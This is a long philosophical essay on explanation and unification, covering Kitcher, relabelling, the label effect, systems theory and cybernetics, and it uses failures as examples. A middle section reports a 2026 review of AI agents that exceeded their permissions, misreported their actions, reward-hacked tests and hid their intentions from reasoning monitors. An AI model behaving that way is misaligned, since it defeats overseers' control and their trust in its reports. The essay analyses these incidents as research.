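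Ducheyne argues in *Newton's Notion and Practice of Unification* that even Newton's explanations do not all follow one pattern. Newton's theory implies that the sea should rise and fall twice a day, but at the harbour of Batsha, in what is now Vietnam, the water stood still on the day after the moon crossed the equator. Newton supposed that two equal tides reached the harbour by different routes, six hours apart, so that one rose as the other fell. Ducheyne calls this ad hoc and points out that other harbours need other suppositions. A defender of Kitcher can answer that the same forces act in every harbour and that a ship's crew could look for the two channels. That is a good answer, but defenders of many theories of failure can't give it. Those theories also need a new supposition for each disaster, often about somebody's hidden motives, which are much harder to check than a sea channel.

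### Patterns that fit everything

The simplest pattern for deriving many conclusions is "A, therefore A", where A can be any statement we accept. "God willed that A, and whatever God wills happens, therefore A" is nearly as simple. Both patterns cover every known fact, including facts about failed bridges and hospital readmissions. Kitcher calls such unification *spurious*. His theory is supposed to exclude it because the patterns have almost no stringency, since anything can replace A. They are even emptier than the claim that opium makes people sleep because it has a power to do so.

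But a spurious pattern can get its stringency from a genuine one, as Gijsbers (2011) shows in *Explanation and determination*. We could list all the conclusions that the common-descent pattern yields, then write a new pattern, "A, therefore A", with the instruction that A must be on the list. The new pattern yields the same conclusions and is at least as restrictive, but it explains nothing. If we did the same for every pattern in science, we would have a system as unified as the present one in which every fact explained itself.

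Kitcher saw this danger in 1981 and proposed that unification is spurious if loosening the filling instructions would let us derive any sentence at all. Gijsbers argues that this rule excludes some ordinary logical arguments that do explain, such as that a rose is red because John planted it and John plants only red roses. Gijsbers also argues that the rule allows circular arguments such as "A is bigger than the moon, therefore A is bigger than the moon", because loosening the instructions would only let us derive sentences saying that something is bigger than the moon.

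In 1989 Kitcher added that the categories in a pattern must be ones scientists can generalise from. We can infer something about the next emerald after examining many emeralds, but we can't learn about a category such as "emeralds or tax returns" that way. "Conclusions on my list" doesn't look like a suitable category either, so the requirement may block the trick. But Gijsbers considers the 1989 theory just as vulnerable as the earlier one.

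Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert offer a simpler remedy, which Gijsbers accepts as an account of unification, though not of explanation. They consider an argument's premises as well as its conclusions. A theory unifies more when it lets us derive a fact that we previously had to accept without derivation, and less with every new hypothesis it needs. "A, therefore A" adds no unification, since we have to accept A in order to derive it. A hypothesis that accounts for only one fact reduces unification more than deriving that fact increases it. This helps check theories of failure, such as one that attributes ten disasters to perverse incentives but has to assume a different unrecorded incentive in each. That theory needs ten hypotheses, each of which accounts for only one disaster.

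### The obsessive unifier

Even a stringent pattern might impose order where there is none. The philosopher David Lewis raised this objection by asking what would happen to Kitcher's theory if the world were not unified. Kitcher imagines an "obsessive unifier" who derives events from a few patterns although their real causes are different. Kitcher answered in 1989 that it makes no sense to speak of real causes that would be missing from the best account at the ideal end of inquiry. That account might still need many patterns if the world turned out to be messy.

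*Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier* (Roland, 2008) quotes a more practical answer that Kitcher gave in 1995. He said scientists recognise that no single pattern correctly fits every case, so they have to use many. This is a sensible description of what biologists did with the wings of bats and birds.

Roland doubts that Kitcher's theory lets scientists recognise this. He takes the common-descent pattern and puts "God willed that" in front of every premise, as in "God willed that G and H descend from a common ancestor". He then adds the premise that whatever God wills happens, and the old conclusion follows. The new pattern is exactly as stringent as Darwin's, because anything that correctly fills one also fills the other. Stringency therefore excludes the bare claim that God willed it, but not this version. If we rewrite every pattern in science this way, the number of patterns and the conclusions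 stay the same, and the rewritten patterns arguably unify better than the originals because they all mention God's will.

Roland argues that Kitcher would be reasoning in a circle if he replied that God's will explains nothing in these arguments, because his theory identifies what is explanatory by looking at the best patterns, and God's will appears in all of them. Schurz and Lambert's way of counting may help a little, since the rewritten patterns need an extra premise. Roland proposes accepting that causes exist independently of our patterns.

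One way to test a theory of failure is to remove the cause it names, leave the rest in place, and see whether the failures become less common. A hospital can stop rewarding short stays on half its wards and see whether early discharges fall there, but it has no way to remove God's will from those wards. Phrases such as "the logic of the system" can be added to every explanation of failure, just as "God willed that" can, without making any of them less stringent. If nobody can say what would count as removing the logic of the system while leaving the rest in place, the phrase adds nothing to the explanation.

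### Unifying without explaining

Gijsbers goes further and argues that unification is neither sufficient nor necessary for explanation. Suppose all we know about the inhabitants of a destroyed town comes from a list of their names, their clubs and whether they were bald. Every member of the Rotary club was bald. The rule "all Rotary members are bald" lets us derive dozens of facts on the list, so on both Kitcher's theory and Schurz and Lambert's it should explain why John, a member, was bald, but it obviously doesn't. Similarly, every project on a list of failed technology projects could have had performance targets without the targets explaining the failures.

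We also can't use unification to determine which of two facts explains the other. Barnes (1992) argued that this is fatal to Kitcher's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Newton's laws let us derive the planets' present motions from their future ones as easily as the reverse. The two patterns are equally unified, but we don't think that where Mars will be next year explains where it is now. A defender of unification could reply that fundamental physics has no preferred direction, but Kitcher can't, because he wanted to recover our ordinary judgments about causes. People who explain failures often reason backwards too, inferring from a disaster that someone must have had a bad incentive and then citing that incentive to explain the disaster.

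Gijsbers uses Max Planck's quanta to show that a good explanation doesn't have to unify. Planck assumed that matter emits and absorbs radiation only in fixed packets of energy. This explained the spectrum of radiation from hot bodies, even though the established physics of the time held that energy could vary continuously. Quanta later unified a great deal of physics, but if the explanation was already good before then, its quality didn't depend on that unification. In Roche and Sober's more everyday example, a rose and a fire hydrant are both red, and the right explanation gives each its own cause. Someone who insisted on a common cause would understand the case less well.

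Another awkward consequence of Kitcher's theory is that if one thing explains a fact, nothing else can. Roche and Sober credit this point to James Woodward. In the hospital example, the managers' reward and the doctors' signatures were both needed for the harm, so a theory that lets only one of them explain it leaves out useful information.

Gijsbers concludes that unification matters because it makes a theory's premises easier to believe. Roche and Sober also treat it as a possible guide to belief. So a single-cause theory may deserve some credit for its breadth, even if breadth doesn't make it an explanation. The amount of credit depends on whether the unification is evidence that the theory is true.

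### When unification is evidence

The history of science offers mixed evidence on whether a theory's unifying power is a sign that it is true. Kitcher compares Darwin with Alfred Wegener, who proposed in the early twentieth century that continents move. Both theories connected facts that had seemed separate. Darwin also answered the main objections to evolution, such as the gaps in the fossil record. Wegener could not answer a seemingly compelling argument that continents cannot move, so geologists in the 1920s and 1930s dismissed his theory despite its unifying power. By the end of the 1960s, most geologists had accepted that continents move. The theory's unifying power had been a sign of the truth, though geologists had reasons not to rely on it alone.

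*A Bayesian account of the virtue of unification* (Myrvold, 2003) explains what kind of unification can count as evidence. Bayesians judge a theory by how probable it makes what we observe. On Myrvold's account, a theory unifies two facts when it makes one of them informative about the other. The total support the theory gets from the two facts is then the support from each one separately plus a term for the unification. The preference for unified theories therefore follows from the ordinary rules of probability, and scientists don't need to assume it beforehand.

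Suppose a hospital's heart ward and lung ward each have a bad month half the time. According to a unifying theory, pressure from managers gives both wards a bad month or neither. According to a rival theory, each ward's bad months have their own causes and are independent of the other ward's.

| What happens in a month | Unifying theory | Rival theory |
|---|---|---|
| Both wards have a bad month | 0.5 | 0.25 |
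| Only the heart ward does | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only the lung ward does | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither does | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If we learn only that the heart ward had a bad month, or only that the lung ward did, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5, or 1, and we can't choose between the theories. But if we learn that both had a bad month, the ratio is 0.5/0.25, which favours the unifying theory by two to one.

For any theory T, we can measure how far it ties facts A and B together by

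U(T) = P(A and B | T) / (P(A | T) × P(B | T)).

The likelihood ratio for both facts is the ratio for A, times the ratio for B, times U for the first theory divided by U for the second. Here it is 1 × 1 × (2/1) = 2. (Myrvold's version uses logarithms, so it adds where this one multiplies.) If the wards match for ten months in a row, and the months are independent, the ratio grows to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But a single month in which only one ward does badly would refute the unifying theory.

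A third theory attributes everything to "systemic pressures" and gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 0.25. The rival does the same, so two bad wards don't favour the third theory over the rival. Its supporters can explain any month after the fact, so no month counts in its favour.

*On the Evidential Import of Unification* (Myrvold, 2016) distinguishes this kind of unification from the kind in which a theory gives similar facts a common origin. Only the first adds to a theory's support, while the second may at best help people decide which theories to consider. Common causes in Reichenbach's sense still count, because they make one fact informative about another. In the earlier example of two hospitals with one software supplier, the shared updates made waves of early discharges coincide about 6.7 times as often as they would by chance. A claim that two disasters both "came from"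 capitalism or human nature doesn't get the same support unless it changes how probable one disaster is given the other.

Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid (2025), in *Unification and Surprise*, object that Myrvold takes too narrow a view of what counts as evidence. They argue that evidence should include observations outside the field a theory is meant to cover. One such observation might be how often similar unifying theories have succeeded elsewhere. If most had succeeded, we would have some reason to trust a new one before testing it. That argument has some appeal in physics, but it would give much less support to a theory of failure, because broad theories of human affairs have a far worse record.

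### A loose and a strict theory of incentives

"Misaligned incentives cause technological failure" is a popular single-cause theory, but people can mean very different things by it. In its loose form, it is roughly the claim that the people or machines involved had an incentive to do X, X was not what others wanted, and therefore the technology failed, where X can be almost anything. In the hospital example, the managers had an incentive to shorten stays, the suppliers to sell complicated software, the hospital to compete for funds, and the tired doctors to sign quickly. The loose theory fits all four explanations, so it can't help anyone choose between them. If the hospital had kept patients too long, someone could have blamed an incentive to fill beds. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, which are true even of hospitals where nothing goes wrong, because nobody's incentives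 match everyone else's wishes perfectly.

A strict form might run as follows:

1. From a known date, an organisation rewards a group of people, or trains a program, according to measure M.
2. Action B raises M at less cost than the work that M is supposed to stand for.
3. Action B often causes harm H.
4. People or programs under such a reward usually take the cheapest way to raise M that doesn't lose them the reward.
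5. Therefore, after that date, B and H increase more where the reward applies than where it doesn't.

The filling instructions require M to be a figure in the organisation's records and B to be something investigators can count without knowing where the failures happened. In the hospital, M is the average length of stay, B is discharging patients before they meet the medical criteria, and H is a patient's return within two weeks. An investigator can't fill in "pressure" for M or "cutting corners" for B.

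A defender of the loose theory can object that the strict one covers far fewer failures, and Kitcher has no rule for weighing the lost coverage against the added stringency. The loose theory may also be useful as a reminder to ask about incentives. But covering more failures does not make it better supported by the evidence. Suppose the hospital rewards short stays on two of its four wards, and returns within two weeks rise only on those two. Returns could have risen or not on each ward, so there were 16 possible outcomes. The loose theory gives no reason to expect one outcome over another, so we can assign each a probability of 1/16, or about 6%. If the strict theory gives this outcome a probability of 50%, the likelihood ratio is 8 to 1 in its favour. If returns had instead risen on all four wards, and the strict theory gave that a probability of only 2%, the ratio would have been about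 3 to 1 against it.

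## When a theory only renames what it describes

Many people find the loose theory of incentives convincing even though it fits almost any failure. This may be partly because it gives them a name for what went wrong. *Relabelling* means describing known facts in new words without adding anything to check or use. The best-known example is a joke about opium.

### Opium's power to cause sleep

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), doctors ask a medical student why opium makes people sleep. The student answers that opium has a "dormitive virtue", a power whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The doctors applaud and admit the student to the profession. Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* describes how philosophers have since treated the phrase as a byword for failed explanation but disagree about why the explanation fails.

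One complaint is that the answer is circular. If having a dormitive virtue just means reliably causing sleep, the student has repeated the fact instead of explaining it. The student could reply that the virtue is a separate thing inside the opium that causes sleep. That avoids the circularity, but nobody knows anything else about this thing. Nicolas Malebranche, a French philosopher of Molière's time, complained that people who reason this way give fire as many powers as it has effects, such as one for drying things and another for softening them. In Schurz and Lambert's terms, each of these powers is a new hypothesis that accounts for only one fact.

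Another complaint is that the answer lacks causal detail. Taylor quotes the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick, who explains that opium contains substances such as morphine, which resemble chemicals the body makes and bind to receptors in the brain. This detail is useful. Doctors now reverse opioid overdoses with naloxone, which blocks those receptors, and nobody could have worked out that treatment from the phrase "dormitive virtue".

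Still, the student's answer has some content. Taylor points out that it attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. Suppose patients take opium at night, in a quiet room, from a doctor who tells them it will help them sleep. The darkness, the quiet or the doctor's assurance might be putting them to sleep. Someone who attributes the sleep to a power in the opium must expect the drug to work at noon too, in a noisy room, on people who don't know they have taken it. A chemist who accepts the claim also knows to analyze the opium. The pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner did this in the early nineteenth century and isolated morphine.

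This defence works only when someone doubts that the opium is responsible. Molière's doctors don't, because their question already states that opium makes people sleep. Taylor argues more generally that an explanation has to report something the fact depends on and has to suit the context. Some metaphysicians think basic powers explain the laws of nature, so they might accept an answer of this form. In a medical examination, though, the doctors should have wanted to know how opium works.

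### Fake explanations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI risk, developed a similar complaint in a series of 2007 essays. *Fake Explanations* describes a physics teacher who shows students a metal plate next to a hot radiator. The side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. The students suggest air currents or strange metals, and Yudkowsky imagines one who says it must be "because of heat conduction". The teacher had turned the plate around before they came in.

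Heat conduction is a real process that physicists can describe with exact equations. A student who used those equations would have predicted a warm near side and realised that something was wrong. A student who only says "heat conduction" would have said the same if the near side had been warm, so the words don't make either outcome more likely. The same term can therefore be part of a good explanation when one person uses it and only a label when another does.

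Yudkowsky's *The Futility of Emergence* argues that the claim that intelligence is an "emergent" product of neurons tells us just as much if we delete the word "emergent". A defender of the word can answer that it does exclude something. On a common definition, the weight of a heap of sand is not emergent, because it is only the sum of the grains' weights, but the angle at which the heap starts to slide is. That seems right, but in the claim about intelligence the word then excludes only the idea that each neuron contains a little intelligence and the brain adds it up, which hardly anybody believes. Yudkowsky does not object to saying that one thing emerges from another, as long as the speaker goes on to give a specific model of how it does.

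### A substitution test

We can extend Yudkowsky's deletion into a test for theories of failure. We replace the theory's key term with a plain list of the cases it covers, then check whether the new version still supports the same predictions about cases not on the list, recommends the same remedies and rules out the same possibilities. If it does all three, the term was only a label.

A diagnosis of syphilis does more than rename the symptoms. If we replace "syphilis" with "this rash, this damaged aorta and this dementia", we lose the prediction that the same bacterium will turn up in all three and the reason to treat all three with penicillin. We also lose the claim that someone who has never had the infection cannot have this form of dementia. The theory that a hospital, a school and a bank failed because of "misaligned incentives" adds much less. If the phrase stands for whatever went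 wrong in those three places, we can replace it with a list of those problems and lose nothing, except perhaps a reminder to ask about incentives.

A harder example comes from AI. During 2026, AI agents, most of them in training or under evaluation, repeatedly exceeded their permissions, sometimes affecting other organisations' systems or misreporting what they had done. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reviews these incidents and notes that Anthropic called some of its models' behaviour "recklessness", meaning that a model persists despite likely harm. Suppose someone says that Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, caused harm because it was reckless.

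If "reckless" only means that the model persisted in the recorded cases, we can replace it with a list of those cases and lose nothing. If it refers to a lasting trait, the substitution loses a good deal:

- The trait predicts that Mythos 5 will also take harmful risks in quite different tasks, such as managing files or spending money.
- It suggests retraining the model, whereas a list of cases might equally suggest clearer instructions or a better test environment.
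- It excludes the possibility that any model would have done the same in that situation.

When Anthropic replicated its incidents, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%. The choice of model therefore makes a large difference, as the opium does in the student's answer. Circumstances matter too. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked significantly less often when it had more signs that the attack was unauthorised. Neither result shows that Mythos 5 would be reckless in other kinds of task. Until someone tests that, Lemieux and Abouzeid are right to use "recklessness" as the name of a pattern rather than a trait.

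A term that adds nothing today may turn out to stand for a real cause, as "dormitive virtue" arguably did, so supporters of a young theory might call this test unfair. But if they rely on that defence, they are admitting that they have a guess about where to look, which is a reason to fund a search for the cause but not yet a remedy.

### Why names satisfy

Psychologists have tested whether a name that adds no information makes an explanation more satisfying. *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) reports an experiment in which 160 American adults each read one of four short stories about someone who behaved strangely. In one story, Randy took an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokingly told him to. Half the participants read an explanation that only described the person's tendency, which in Randy's case was to imitate others and obey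 commands. The other half read the same description after a made-up name for the tendency. Randy's was called "Depathapy". On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the explanations at 4.40 on average with the name and 3.40 without it. They also blamed the person less when the tendency had a name.

The researchers then changed the wording to find out why. With 160 new participants, they called the tendency "a condition" in both versions, and the named version still scored higher (4.39 against 3.58). With another 160, both versions described a condition that *causes* the tendency, and the name made no significant difference. The named version scored 4.08. The article's table gives 3.74 for the unnamed version, but the tests reported in the text imply about 4.3, so the table probably contains a misprint.

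Giffin and colleagues conclude that people treat a name as a sign of a hidden cause. Once the text mentions a cause, the name adds nothing. Inferring a cause from a name is reasonable in medicine, where a disease usually gets a name because doctors have found that something connects its symptoms. It is less reasonable for a theory of failure, which anyone can name before finding a cause.

The effect of the name seems real, but the reason is less certain. Aslanov and colleagues (2022), in *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, repeated the first experiment in Russian with 314 people, most of them students. Participants again found the named explanations more satisfying, but the name did not make them more likely to believe in a common cause. In a second experiment, 133 students recalled the stories a week later. Those who had read the name tended to forget it and use words such as "disease"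 or "kleptomania" instead. Aslanov and colleagues think people mainly use the name to decide which area of their knowledge to apply, in this case what they know about illness. If so, names from a familiar subject should have an especially strong effect. Hemmatian and Sloman report in *Explaining without Information* that people also judge explanations to be better when they contain a commonly used label, even if the label only names the thing it is supposed to explain.

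Technical detail can have a similar effect. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor asked 259 people to each rate 12 explanations, drawn from six sciences, on a scale from −3 to 3. Half of the explanations were deliberately bad. One was meant to explain why male lizards bob their heads when other males are near. It said that the lizards are looking for mates and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season, which doesn't explain why they bob at other males. Some participants read versions with an irrelevant addition from a more basic science, such as a sentence about testosterone.

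The additions raised the average rating from 1.04 to 1.26. Among participants recruited online, they raised the ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99, but those of good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80. In the social sciences, however, they lowered the ratings. Explanation quality mattered far more than the additions did, with good explanations averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes the irrelevant neuroscience in earlier experiments of this kind as mostly a translation of what was already in the description.

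Later researchers have had trouble repeating the general result. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, failed to find it in three preregistered experiments, some using the original materials. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another failure. That failure is weaker evidence because the replication also didn't find a clear preference for good explanations over bad ones, which was a particularly strong result in the original.

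The evidence is better for neuroscience alone. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study of 430 people in which irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of explanations, mostly among those with less expertise. Participants at every level of expertise still preferred the good explanations, though by a surprisingly small margin. So a reader's sense that a theory has explained something is weak evidence that it has, especially when the reader doesn't know the field its terms come from.

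### Criminology and AI agents

*Deviant Machines* borrows its terms from criminology. Lemieux and Abouzeid call the AI agents in their record "deviant" rather than "criminal" because "criminal" would imply intent. By "deviant" they mean that the agents departed from a rule somebody held. They divide the record, which runs from February to September 2026, into 18 incidents and compare it with 11 families of theory. Both researchers coded every incident independently, then settled their disagreements.

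Lemieux and Abouzeid grade their conclusions at three levels, which correspond roughly to likelihood ratios. The weakest is *structural correspondence*, a shared form that a theory can have even if its rivals fit better. *Explanatory plausibility* means that the theory accounts for the sequence of events at least as well as its rivals, with a likelihood ratio of at least about 1. *Causal support* requires evidence that favors the theory over its rivals, with a ratio well above 1. They claim only structural correspondence for the theories that fitted best.

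| Theory | What it describes | How it fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Routine activity | A likely offender finds a suitable target with no capable guardian | Fitted |
| Organisational deviance and safety science | Organisations miss warnings and weaken safeguards through decisions that each seem reasonable | Fitted in structure |
| Differential opportunity | Offenders have illegitimate means within reach | Fitted |
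| Strain | People under pressure to reach a goal, with no legitimate way to do it, find a way of their own | Fitted in part |
| General strain | Anger and other negative emotions lead to crime | Did not transfer |
| Self-control | Offenders act impulsively, with little thought for the future | Did not fit |

The theories that fitted best assume nothing about what goes on inside the offender. That makes them easier to apply to machines but also harder to prove wrong. In routine activity theory, for example, Lemieux and Abouzeid follow other criminologists in holding that a guardian has to be capable and not merely present. If an agent does harm despite a safeguard, we can then say that the safeguard was not capable, and the theory fits again, but "there was no capable guardian" comes close to meaning "nobody stopped it". To avoid this, investigators would have to rate each safeguard's capability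 before an incident and check whether agents do more harm where the ratings are low.

Strain theory, which the sociologist Robert Merton proposed in 1938, makes a more specific claim. Applied to AI agents, it predicts that they will turn to forbidden methods when they have no permitted way to succeed. The largest incident fits this prediction. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the discussion on the agents' shared message board concerned those 198. However, the UK AI Security Institute found the same behaviour in some agents whose instructions did not contain an error that had left others without a permitted solution.

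Reward hacking could also explain the 93%. An agent trying to maximise its score has no need to cheat on tasks it can solve honestly, so its cheating would also concentrate on the unsolved ones. The figure is therefore about equally likely whether strain or reward hacking is the cause. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that reward hacking explains several of the incidents at least as well as strain does, and that faulty test environments and unclear permissions account for many of the cases in which agents exceeded their limits. Agents that seem to learn bad habits from one another may simply be copies of the same model responding alike to the same files.

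The record gives us almost no way to tell these explanations apart. It consists of departures that somebody noticed and disclosed, with no matching cases where agents faced the same pressure and behaved well. Only the Institute reported its total number of runs (122, of which 10 contained unsanctioned actions). Several of the 18 incidents also come from the same organisation and test environment, so they are not 18 independent observations. Anyone who compares 11 families of theory with one record should also expect a few to fit.

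Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that the criminological theories still add to the technical ones by suggesting where to look for a remedy. Reward hacking points developers to the reward, while strain theory points them to the blocked task, which suggests giving agents a permitted way to stop. OpenAI now rewards agents for stopping safely. But an engineer could have proposed this without knowing Merton's strain theory, since it changes the reward. A better test would let some agents stop without rewarding them for it. This option should reduce violations if the lack of a permitted way out drives the behaviour, but agents that simply pursue the score should ignore it.

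### Why self-control theory did not fit

*A General Theory of Crime* (1990), by the criminologists Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi, attributes most crime to a single cause, low self-control, which makes people impulsive and short-sighted. The AI agents behaved very differently. They worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in Anthropic's incidents, and for days in the largest incident.

Lemieux and Abouzeid do not count this as a refutation, because Gottfredson and Hirschi never meant their theory to apply to systems that optimise for a goal. That is fair, but then the same record can't confirm Merton's theory of human behaviour either. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat both theories the same way and say they have tested neither theory.

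The poor fit is still informative, because self-control theory describes something that could have been missing from the record, and it was. A supporter could rescue the theory by saying that an agent that cannot stop after 34 hours has no self-control, but then both haste and persistence would count as low self-control, and the term would no longer rule anything out. If the theory is left unchanged, the mismatch gives researchers a reason to measure how long an agent persists after it meets an obstacle, which they might not have thought to do if every theory had fitted.

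### What renaming can do well

A new name can bring together cases that people had treated separately. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that the term "misalignment" keeps attention on the developer, although other companies' platforms and the victims' own security were also involved. They ask who could have controlled the agent, the target or the setting, and use the answers to list organisations that could each have prevented some of the harm. The list is useful even if routine activity theory is close to circular.

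A shared name can also help people apply remedies from one field in another. Criminologists know that when police or shopkeepers block one route to a crime, some offenders find another. Lemieux and Abouzeid find similar sequences in the AI record and recommend that developers look for new routes after every fix. A developer can check whether that advice helps without deciding whether offenders and language models have anything deeper in common.

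The wrong name can lead people to the wrong remedy, though. "Deterrence" suggests punishing bad behaviour, which a developer might do by penalising a model whenever its written reasoning reveals a plan to cheat. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) in which models trained this way kept misbehaving and hid their intentions. Criminologists have a better term, *restrictive deterrence*, which describes offenders who respond to punishment by changing how they offend but don't stop. Lemieux and Abouzeid offer it only as an analogy, since nobody has shown that the cause is the same in people and machines.

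A borrowed theory can also suggest what to measure. In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed that people excuse an offence to themselves before they commit it. Researchers have never been able to test the order directly, because they collect offenders' accounts afterwards. But language models often write out their reasoning before they act. In the 2026 record, some agents noted that an action was against the rules and went ahead, while others noted this and refused. If Sykes and Matza's idea carries over, agents that write an excuse should break the rule more often than agents that only note the rule. This written reasoning may not show why a model acts, but researchers can check whether the excuses predict the violations.

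## General theories of systems and what they delivered

The criminological theories that fitted the AI incidents did so only in form. Since the 1940s, several research programmes have tried to build general sciences from such similarities. Their founders looked for one equation or diagram that would fit systems made of different things, such as cells, firms, machines and piles of sand. A shared form does sometimes explain why different systems behave alike, and the clearest case comes from physics.

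### Why water and magnets behave alike

In a sealed, pressurised vessel, liquid water and steam can exist side by side with different densities. As the temperature rises towards 374 °C, the two densities approach each other, and at that *critical point* the difference disappears. A heated magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature of its own. Close to the critical point, both quantities follow a *power law*, which means that one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed power:

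M ∝ (T_c − T)^β

Here M is the density difference or the magnetisation, T is the temperature and T_c is the critical temperature. The *critical exponent* β is about 0.33 both for water and for uniaxial magnets, whose atoms can point only up or down along one axis. In both, M falls by about 20% each time the distance to the critical temperature halves. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) notes that the two are made of different atoms that obey different force laws. Physicists say water and these magnets belong to the same *universality class*. *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014) describes this kind of agreement as "quantitatively exact, albeit arcane".

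Physicists explain the agreement with the *renormalization group*, a method for describing a system at larger and larger scales. For a magnet, they group the atoms into small blocks and replace each block with a single arrow that points the way most of its atoms do. Then they work out how strongly the new arrows must influence each other for the magnet to behave as before, and repeat the procedure. With each repetition, most of the numbers that describe the original material, such as the exact reach of the forces between atoms, shrink towards zero. At the critical temperature, the description approaches a *fixed point*, where further grouping no longer changes it. Materials that approach the same fixed point have the same critical exponents.

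Leo Kadanoff proposed the grouping into blocks in the 1960s. According to *Innovations in Statistical Physics* (2014), a first-person history, nobody could complete the theory for six years, until Kenneth Wilson did in 1971. Physicists had noticed the similarity between fluids and magnets long before, and *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) credits their older methods with considerable but partial success. The simplest of those methods also predicted the same β for all these materials, but its value of 0.5 was wrong.

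The renormalization group also shows which details matter. In a magnet only one atom thick, β is 1/8, and magnets whose atoms can point in any direction belong to another class. A system's class doesn't determine its critical temperature. Water's critical temperature of 374 °C depends on the details of the forces between its molecules, which don't affect the exponent.

The bell curve is a simpler example of the same reasoning. If we add two independent copies of a quantity with a lopsided distribution and divide the sum by √2, the spread stays the same, but the standard measure of lopsidedness falls by a factor of √2. Ten rounds of this combine 1,024 copies and reduce that measure to 1/32 of its original value. The result gets closer to a bell curve whatever distribution we started with, as long as the copies are independent and their variance is finite. We therefore know why measurement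 errors and the totals of a hundred dice rolls have similar distributions, and when to expect a different one.

A shared form is an explanation, rather than just a similarity, when we have an argument that the remaining details make no difference and can check that argument's conditions in each case. *Unification*, a philosophical survey, mentions a claim that the energies of atoms in a gas and the incomes of people in rich countries follow the same exponential distribution, and classes it as a fairly minimal kind of unification. Physicists can derive the exponential for the gas because colliding atoms exchange energy at random while the total stays fixed. An economist who wants to borrow that explanation has to show that people exchange income in much the same way, which is far from obvious because economies grow and wages follow contracts.

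### General systems theory

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy wanted a science of systems in general. He thought the same laws recur in biology, economics and engineering because they depend on how parts are organised, not on what the parts are. In *General System Theory* (1968), he counted himself "among the first to introduce" the field and thought it was becoming an important area of research.

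His own growth equation shows what such a law can do. He assumed that an animal takes in material in proportion to its surface area and uses it up in proportion to its mass. If L is the animal's length, it follows that

dL/dt = k(L_max − L),

where k is a constant and L_max is the length at which intake and use balance. For a fish with k = 0.2 per year, the equation implies that it reaches 63% of its full length after five years. A cup of tea that cools at a rate of 0.2 per minute follows the same equation and loses 63% of its excess heat in five minutes. But the reasons are different. The tea loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the room, which has nothing to do with digestion. A thicker cup would slow the cooling, and nobody could learn from this how to feed fish.

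In 1951 the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that once scientists have established the laws of two fields, discovering that the laws have the same form doesn't deepen their understanding of either field. In 1956 the philosopher Roger Buck objected that the concept of a system excludes practically nothing. He also suspected that usually nothing follows from finding an analogy between, say, a cell and a city. In a 1976 book, David Berlinski accused systems theorists of borrowing mathematical notation without proving anything that applied to their subjects.

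Similarities of form do save a great deal of work, as defenders can point out and Hempel accepted. Someone who has solved the equation for tea has solved it for fish, and statistical methods for estimating k carry over too. But only the mathematics carries over, and it was already general before anyone proposed a science of systems. The programme never produced a law of systems in general that an experiment could have refuted. Its founder, Bertalanffy, did better with narrower ideas. Drack's *Ludwig von Bertalanffy's Organismic View on the Theory of Evolution* mentions Bertalanffy's work on organisms as open systems, which stay in a steady state while matter flows through them, and adds that researchers in some areas still refer to his growth equations. Fisheries scientists, who are among them, can test the equation on real fish and separately test whether intake follows surface area.

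### What the theorems of cybernetics prove

Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Unlike general systems theory, it has theorems. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved the best known of them, the *law of requisite variety*, which people often summarise as "only variety can destroy variety".

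Suppose a hospital faces 12 kinds of emergency with 3 treatments, and each treatment has a different outcome for each kind of emergency. At least one treatment must be used for four or more kinds, so there will be at least four different outcomes, whatever the doctors choose. In general, with D disturbances and R responses, the number of outcomes is at least D/R. To get every patient to the same outcome, the hospital needs at least 12 treatments.

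The proof is sound, but it depends on the assumption that one treatment never has the same outcome for two emergencies. That assumption can fail: a broad-spectrum antibiotic cures many different infections, and a roof keeps out rain, hail and snow. The law therefore doesn't show that a complicated environment always requires a complicated organisation, although management writers often cite it for that. It doesn't show that variety is enough either, since a hospital could have 12 treatments that all fail.

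In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published the *good regulator theorem* in a paper titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They proved a narrower claim. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states it as follows: among regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest ones are *homomorphic images* of the system. This means only that such a regulator has one fixed response to each state of the system, though several states may share a response.

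Conant and Ashby measured unpredictability by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Always giving the response that leads to the more common outcome would lower the entropy. So in the best regulators, all responses to a given state lead to the same outcome. Choosing between those responses at random adds needless complexity, so the simplest of these regulators always gives the same response to a given state.

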